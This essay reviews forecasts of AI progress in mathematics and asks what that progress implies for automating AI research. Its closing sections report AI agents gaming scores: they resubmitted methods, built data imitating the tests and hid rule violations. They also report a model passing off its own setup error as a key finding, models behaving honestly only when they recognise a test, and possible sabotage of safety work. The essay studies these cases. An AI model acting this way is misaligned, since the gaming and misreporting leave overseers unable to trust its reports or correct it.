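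The results of October and November weaken the part about intuition. Claude's suggestions during the proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised Alpöge, and a long proof requires many good choices about what to prove next. But the goal was fixed, so each step could be judged by whether it helped to reach it. Someone choosing a research direction has no such goal to work back from, so the results do not contradict Litt on that point.

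In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that Tao's five stages start too late because they assume somebody already has a claim to prove. Before Alan Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could be turned into a mathematical object. Galois had to introduce groups to explain why some polynomial equations can be solved by radicals and others cannot, and no list of examples could have done that. Systems like FunSearch look for the best object of a kind that people have already specified, such as a cap set. Gangloff thinks current models cannot invent a new kind of object because they mostly recombine existing ideas, but acknowledges that this is a conjecture based on what the models have done so far.

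### Does taste matter if machines can try everything?

A company that can attempt thousands of questions at once may not need to choose them well. Suppose that one open question in 100 matters, and a system solves 5% of the questions it tries. If it tries 4,000, it will solve about 200, of which about two will matter. A mathematician with good taste might choose questions of which one in five matters. The same system would need to try only 200 of those to get two important answers. But if each attempt costs a few dollars, the 3,800 extra attempts may cost less than the mathematician's time.

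Someone still has to find the two important answers among the 200. An automatic judge that kept 80% of the important answers and 20% of the rest would leave about 41 to read and would sometimes discard an important one. Trying everything therefore still requires taste, but only after the proofs exist, when judging is easier because the methods are visible too.

Human selection still plays a large part in practice. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the curator of the Erdős problems website chose 68 problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting. He had previously criticised using the whole collection to measure AI progress, partly because its problems vary so much in importance. He used Erdős's own judgement only as a guide, leaving out some problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes and including many that had no prize.

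Solving open problems in bulk can also leave a field short of questions. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) collected open problems in algebraic combinatorics that were expected to be too hard for public models. GPT-6 Astra spent two hours on each, and none of its answers passed the paper's checks. OpenAI's internal system then proposed solutions to 21, and the paper judges 10 of them genuine. The paper now asks whether it is ethical to use AI to solve a large share of a field's open problems. A field in that position would need new questions faster, which would make the ability to pose good ones more valuable.

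Trying everything also works only for questions someone has already stated. There is no list of possible definitions to work through, and Gangloff's results suggest that a definition's value is hard to judge from its form. Gangloff proposes that a system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how much it later uses them. A system that proves theorems quickly could find out in days whether a definition shortens its proofs, though mathematicians might take much longer to decide whether it improves their understanding.

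## What did mathematicians predict, and what happened?

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They had recently written a program that proved simple theorems of logic, but no computer had done what they predicted by 1968. Most recent forecasts have instead predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Forecasts made before 2021

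Around 2000, Timothy Gowers predicted in *Rough Structure and Classification* that computers would transform pure mathematical research within a century. He imagined an intermediate stage in which mathematicians would talk through problems with a program. In his sample conversation, a mathematician asks whether certain large sets must contain three evenly spaced numbers. The program replies that they must, because the spacing could be zero, so the mathematician has to rule that out. AI systems in 2026 found trivial counterexamples to several published conjectures in much the same way.

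*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those invited, when AI would reach 32 milestones. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would match the best Putnam contestants within about 34 years, or by about 2050. The median respondent also gave even odds that AI would routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of top journals within about 43 years, or by about 2059.

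In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score on a past Putnam. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in a paper that Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The survey's forecasts for the two milestones were about nine years apart. AI systems have not fully reached the second milestone, because people still choose nearly all the important theorems.

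In one part of a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), only two people answered the question about proving theorems. One gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the milestone within 3.5 years, and the other gave a 50% chance within 40 years. The first also gave a 90% chance within five years, but AI did not reach it by then.

In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy argued that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. He recalls that mathematicians took this as a joke, since it rested on two data points. He now considers the estimate conservative, which is reasonable for precisely stated theorems.

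### The bet on an IMO gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they would differ. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI system would win gold at one of the four IMOs from 2022 to 2025 (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

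Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it did not, Christiano would gain only a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later accepted that doubling was too large an adjustment, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

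The July 2025 medals favoured Yudkowsky, although one commenter doubted that they met the exact conditions. But Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought gold unlikely. Early traders on the prediction site Manifold were more optimistic, and one of Christiano's readers reported betting the traders' estimate down from 58% to 40%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. No AI system did, partly because of how the hardest problem was chosen. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the rule. Problem 6 normally counted as the hardest, but problem 3 replaced it if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025, problem 6 counted, and both gold-medal systems failed to solve it. AI systems got full marks in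 2026.

### What people expected from the 2025 olympiad

Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI published an essay on what different results would mean. It noted that AlphaProof had solved the hardest algebra problem of 2024 through a long, tedious case analysis. Many IMO problems can be solved this way, so a system could win a medal through persistence without creativity. According to the essay, creative problem solving was the result to watch for, because it might carry over to research.

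Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Google's and OpenAI's models then solved five problems, including problem 3.

In its second essay, in August, Epoch AI explained why this was less impressive than it sounds. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale for olympiad problems, the five solved problems scored between 5 and 25, and the sixth scored 50. Problem 3 scored just 25, which is medium. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. An earlier version of Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30, so the medals could not show whether the new models were any more capable.

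Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Neither model left a logical gap in its five proofs, even though each had one submission per problem and no program could check proofs written in ordinary language. On three of the five problems, the models took the same straightforward approach as people. But on the easiest, a person can notice that a line must lie along one side of a triangle and remove that line to reduce the problem to a smaller case, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

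Daniel Litt's "Obviously not" dates from July 21, between the two essays. In the statement, which Willison reproduced, Litt gave no date or probability for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is still defensible as a judgement of what the medals showed, but anyone who took it to mean that the proof was many years away was badly wrong.

### Tao and the FrontierMath problems

In 2023, Terence Tao wrote in an essay for Microsoft that AI of 2026, used properly, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. He was right about the date, but "trustworthy" is too strong because AI proofs still need careful checking. In late 2024, he was too cautious when he predicted that AI would take at least several years to solve the hardest sample problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath test.

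Other people involved in FrontierMath thought the same. He, who helped write its fourth and hardest level, remembers a feeling at the launch that AI would not exceed 5% on the first three levels. Within months, scores on those levels were between 10% and 25%. The best score on the fourth level rose from close to zero in April 2025 to about 10% that October and 90% by the summer of 2026.

On July 24, 2026, Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

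### Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu

On March 9, 2025, Litt made fun of exaggerated claims about AI, writing that it would soon smell flowers for people, "better than you ever could". The AI researcher and entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu replied, and they agreed on a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 on AI writing papers good enough for the *Annals* by 2030, and Litt staked $750 against it. At those odds, Litt would break even on average if his chance of losing was 25%, so he presumably thought it was lower.

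Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms:

- By March 2030, the best AI models had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025.
- They had to do the research without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper could use up to $100,000 of computing, which Litt described as a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's paper costs.
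- Litt would be the judge.

The bet was about a repeatable ability, so one lucky paper would not normally settle it, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would.

Litt had thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by 2030, but quite unlikely that it could write one alone. By February 2026, he had changed his mind, writing "I now expect to lose this bet" in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He thought he had misjudged even the existing models. He still questioned whether a model could ask the right question or invent an object as original as a perfectoid space, but he doubted that any part of research was permanently beyond AI.

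On August 1, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that the company put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, a fiftieth of the budget in the bet. That figure leaves out failed attempts at other problems. Litt conceded the bet within days, more than three years early. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but he expected it to do so very soon.

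Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong about the pace. In early 2025, the models already had more mathematical knowledge than any person. A human with that knowledge would almost certainly do excellent research, but the models did not, so they seemed to lack other abilities. Some of those abilities proved much easier to add than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so strong in other ways.

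He had also expected AI to do mathematics more the way people do, and had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now says that this is "definitely not true", and that the models' best work covers a fairly small part of what mathematicians do.

Litt had considered this possibility when he made the bet. While discussing its terms, he wondered what to do if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and said he would give Besiroglu the benefit of the doubt. One trader, Bayesian, thought AI had more than a 70% chance of competing with mathematicians by 2030 but less than a 35% chance of dominating them, reasoning that some parts of mathematics are like chess and others are not.

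### Surveys and markets on famous problems

Many forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. In his essay on AI, Tao writes the general forecast as a template in which AI tools will soon do some research tasks, with blanks for the tasks, fields, cost, amount of human supervision and success rate. People who seem to disagree may only be filling in the blanks differently.

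The largest survey came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected forecasts from 339 experts. LEAP asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The table compares its answers with those from several forecasting sites:

- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a journal to publish its proof.
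- clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025.
- Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires an accepted proof.
- Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* requires AI to do more than 90% of the work.

| Forecast made | Source | Event | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
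|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem alone | Median: December 2033 | Unsettled |
| By mid-2025 | clearthis and Caracoa | AI solves one before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one before 2030 | 31% | AI helped to solve two |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2030 | 20.4% | Two solved, awaiting official recognition |
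| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | The same by 2040 | 60% | As above |
| April 2026 | Manifold | AI settles one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% | AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem alone | Median: December 2035 | Unsettled |

The median date forecast on Metaculus moved back by two years, to a later date, while AI was solving harder problems. But the median came from only 14 forecasters in January 2025 and 17 in mid-2026, so a few newcomers could have moved it.

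Some of the figures are low because of the rules for counting a problem as solved. LEAP requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution. This takes at least two years from publication, so the results of autumn 2026 cannot qualify before autumn 2028. Dan Mayland, who discussed the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. Another market, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, excludes counterexamples, so the Navier–Stokes result would not count.

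Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. Mayland gave the most weight to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the seven problems. Past experience suggested a low figure, since the problems were about a century old on average and people had solved only one. Hassabis's timing was almost exactly right for Navier–Stokes, although other people and companies produced the solutions.

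### Did the medals contain a warning?

A gold medal can be weak evidence for rapid progress even if rapid progress then follows. Suppose that in July 2025 someone gave a 10% chance that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within 18 months, and thought gold was 90% likely if that would happen and 60% likely otherwise. The medals would raise the 10% estimate only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. Someone could therefore interpret the medals correctly and still be surprised in November 2026.

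Epoch AI's argument therefore still holds. How OpenAI won gold may have deserved more attention. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as stressing that the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. A general method that produced reliable proofs without a proof checker was more likely to carry over to research than one designed for olympiads. At the time, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that its method was general.

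Later methods also contributed much to these results. Lean checked the longest proofs, large teams of agents ran for days, and experts guided some of the projects. A model found the unit distance counterexample in a single attempt, without any of this help, but companies have disclosed too little about how they train their models to show how much the methods of 2025 contributed to that one.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

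The sceptics often identified real weaknesses but had no good way to estimate how long those weaknesses would last. *Where is mathematics going?*, a set of slides by Buzzard from 2025 or earlier, includes the objection that a single false claim can destroy a whole argument. That is true, and it is why proof checking mattered so much. One trader on the Litt market put the chance of success in single digits because models would have to write 25 pages of unusual mathematics without a mistake, and added that this might take "a complete integration with Lean". Systems of that kind were proving major theorems within about a year.

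The same trader judged AI by the public models, which constantly made mistakes. Another trader complained that, more than six months after the 2025 medals, no public model could match those results. Companies' unreleased models were ahead of anything outsiders could test, so even a careful user would have underestimated what was coming.

The assumption that machines would acquire abilities in the same order as humans misled both sceptics and some optimists. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compares the olympiad medals to entering an ambitious university course, and the First Proof results of February 2026 to finishing graduate school. But a human graduate can do many things that those AI systems could not. Sceptics expected the missing abilities to hold AI back, while some optimists expected success at one kind of research to bring success at all the others.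 One trader calculated that a company able to buy *Annals* papers for $100,000 each could exceed a year of the world's mathematical research for $400 million. The calculation holds only if AI can write every kind of paper that mathematicians need.

Epoch AI had also suspected that long, uninspired calculation would not work for most interesting mathematics. AI systems have since settled famous questions through persistence, wide reading and trying unpromising routes. Another trader had foreseen one such route, pointing out that an AI could earn an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture.

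Some of the low forecasts may still have been reasonable, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The same rapid advance in 2026 caused nearly all of the misses, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Szegedy's successful forecast is weak evidence for simple extrapolation, because Simon and Newell were just as confident about the trend in 1958, and the result they expected took decades longer than they predicted.

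In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years earlier, many of his colleagues said they would start to worry when AI solved a Millennium problem. He criticises people who choose a new test each time AI passes the last one, and wants sceptics to admit their mistakes. He also does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), also by a mathematician, objects to predictions that machines will replace mathematicians. It argues that these predictions assume the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems, when it is also to discover important truths and understand how they are connected. This objection could hold even if Aaronson is right about proofs. Nearly all the forecasts that give a date concern proofs and test scores, which are easier to judge than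 whether an AI system has found a good question or built a useful theory.

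## What does mathematics tell us about automating science and AI research?

AI systems first reached a gold-medal score at the IMO in July 2025, and 16 months later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. If AI progresses as quickly in other research, it could soon do much of scientists' work. People argue most about automating AI research, because a company that did so could use its AI systems to build better ones, which could then build better ones still.

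### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel starts with signs that AI already speeds up AI development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

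Patel then turns to mathematics as a preview. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but they won olympiad gold in 2025 and solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that the models solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability.

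Patel argues that AI research needs good questions and new theory less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so settling thousands of minor conjectures helps them only a little. AI companies want training methods that work, even if nobody can explain why, so trying thousands of small changes could be very valuable.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Researchers already knew about attention, its main mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI research has depended partly on persistently combining known ideas, which is also how a model found the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.

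Patel concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI would then improve fast enough to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps by 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have expected this to take at least most of a decade.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had shortened its own forecasts three days earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

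Lifland and colleagues also relied mainly on METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2⁰·⁸. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2.

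They then used several methods to forecast a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

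All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because they rely heavily on recent data from one or two companies. The forecasts also change quickly. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. An earlier scenario from the same group, *AI 2027*, had instead overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75%.

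Two of the methods also require an estimate of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the full model's median case, AI in September 2026 has the research taste of a median human researcher. There is no established way to measure research taste, and the tests described below suggest that this estimate may be too high.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he questions the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems learn to use a fixed supply of computing power and data far more efficiently, and each improvement helps them find the next. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years because he sees too little evidence that the loop would continue for long. His median date for full automation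 is 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this difference matters less than it seems, since even a 20% chance would justify serious preparation. Paul Christiano falls between them, giving a one-in-three chance in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

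### Three kinds of research compared

Whether progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere depends on how similar the work is:

| | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check results cheaply? | Yes, for a proof in Lean | Yes for a test score, no for the importance of a finding | Rarely, since someone may have to repeat the experiment |
| What is scarce? | Computing power for the AI systems | Computing power for the AI systems and for experiments | Equipment, materials and skilled staff |
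| How long is the wait for a result? | Minutes to days once a formal proof exists | Half an hour for a small training run, months for a large one | Days to years |
| Who sets the questions? | Mathematicians, who have left many open problems | Companies, which have a standing goal of better models | Scientists and the bodies that fund them |

Faster thinking speeds up research less when the research needs experiments. If thinking takes up 95% of a mathematics project and AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 9.5% + 5% = 14.5% of its original time, so it is about seven times as fast. If a laboratory project is half thinking and half experiments, the same AI reduces its time to 5% + 50% = 55% of the original, so it is less than twice as fast.

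Robots can do some of the experiments. King describes Adam, a robot system for studying yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs. Both predate today's language models, so automating this cycle in a narrow area did not require AI that could do research mathematics. But choosing experiments faster does not shorten the time yeast takes to grow.

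AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers and need no robots, but large ones use many expensive chips. Even a study that Patel helped to run, on why the early stage of language-model training has improved since 2019, may have cost as much as $100,000 in computing. It found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argues that this finding favours automation, because most of the gains came from filtering data and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

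In the same discussion, Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a metric before an AI system can improve it. In her view, turning vague goals into metrics that a system cannot cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. An improvement in one area also often helps in others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for writing and images.

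Patel's answer is convincing for general ability, which shows up in many different scores. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a surprising result is important or whether a model is honest when nobody is testing it. Even skills that are easy to test do not advance together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

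### Agents that improve a safety score

Some of the best evidence that AI can do research outside mathematics comes from AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (flattering users' mistaken beliefs) and answering disguised harmful requests.

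For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their code and results on a forum and a leaderboard.

Each method was scored on three to five public tests by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%, so the agents had to improve the behaviour across all the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

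On all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the result on a test that the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for more testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvements did not generalise, so the results depended heavily on which tests people had chosen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results either. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960 in model use ($4 an hour each), compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours ($150 an hour).

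However, the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Picking the highest of many imprecise scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI. The result does show that agents can find useful methods when they can make many attempts and get a reliable score for each.

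### Research that people have to judge

The results are worse when success depends on a person's judgement. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders held the models to the same standards as employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

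The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this does not make the work two-thirds automated, because the missing third may be the hardest part. In one experiment, for example, Astra set the output limit too low for the tested models to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in the setup.

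*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

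Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

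The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents thought of directions much like the authors', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. These reviewers identified many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

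When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. But the study covered only two projects, the authors knew that AI had written the papers, and both models are older than those behind the mathematical results of October and November.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), isolates the ability to judge research. Models had to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

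### Is measurement what makes the difference?

Together, these studies suggest that AI is strong at research when a program or proof checker can measure success, and weaker when a person has to judge it. The same division appears in mathematics, where AI systems have proved famous conjectures but have not yet shown they can choose important questions or useful definitions. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to confirm the value of a conceptual breakthrough.

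Feedback may also explain the difference. Chen's agents could make about 150 scored attempts at each problem, whereas models in the *TASTE* test judged each pair without feedback. Perhaps models would judge well if they could learn from their mistakes. But the agents in the conference projects received plenty of criticism and made poor use of it, which is evidence against this. Human judgement is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Some disagreement between models and experts may therefore reflect the experts' inconsistency, but this cannot explain why people did better on *TASTE*.

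This weakness in judgement may also be temporary. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, even though acceptability is a matter of human judgement. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in November, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 in October, though the scores are comparable only if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. Judgement may improve quickly wherever people can find a measurable substitute for it, as it did when researchers trained a model to predict citations.

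It would count against the pattern if agents regularly wrote papers that the original authors would accept on questions with no score to improve, or if a general model matched people's 77% on a new and larger set of research proposals. The pattern would also be wrong if agents stopped making progress on problems with reliable scores and plenty of computing power, since that would suggest that something other than measurement was holding them back.

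Patel's argument does not require AI to have good judgement in every field. If most progress in AI comes from improving measurable scores, AI systems could greatly speed up that progress while still writing poor papers. Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This answer is about full automation, so it is compatible with METR's estimate that AI already makes some of the work much faster.

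### Safety research without a reliable score

This pattern could be a serious problem for AI safety. A company can measure whether a new training method makes a model more capable, but many safety goals have no such measure. If automation speeds up the research that people can score, AI systems may become more capable faster than researchers learn to control them.

Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast this work with harder tasks, such as supervising AI systems on problems that people cannot judge, or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. A model that behaved honestly only when it recognised a test would get a perfect score on a test of honesty. Further efforts to improve that score would not solve the problem, and might teach the model to recognise tests better.

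Agents may also cheat when a score is available. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the tests or hid that they had broken a rule. The monitors could check the code for specific violations, but it is harder to specify what cheating would look like in an argument that a powerful AI system is safe.

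*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. The plan could fail because an AI system sabotages the work or because nobody finds a solution. It could also fail if the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then release an unsafe system, believing it was safe. In mathematics, Lean can reject a persuasive but faulty proof before anyone relies on it, but most safety arguments have no equivalent checker.

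Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve, but people would still have to decide whether to trust it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to do this safely, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.
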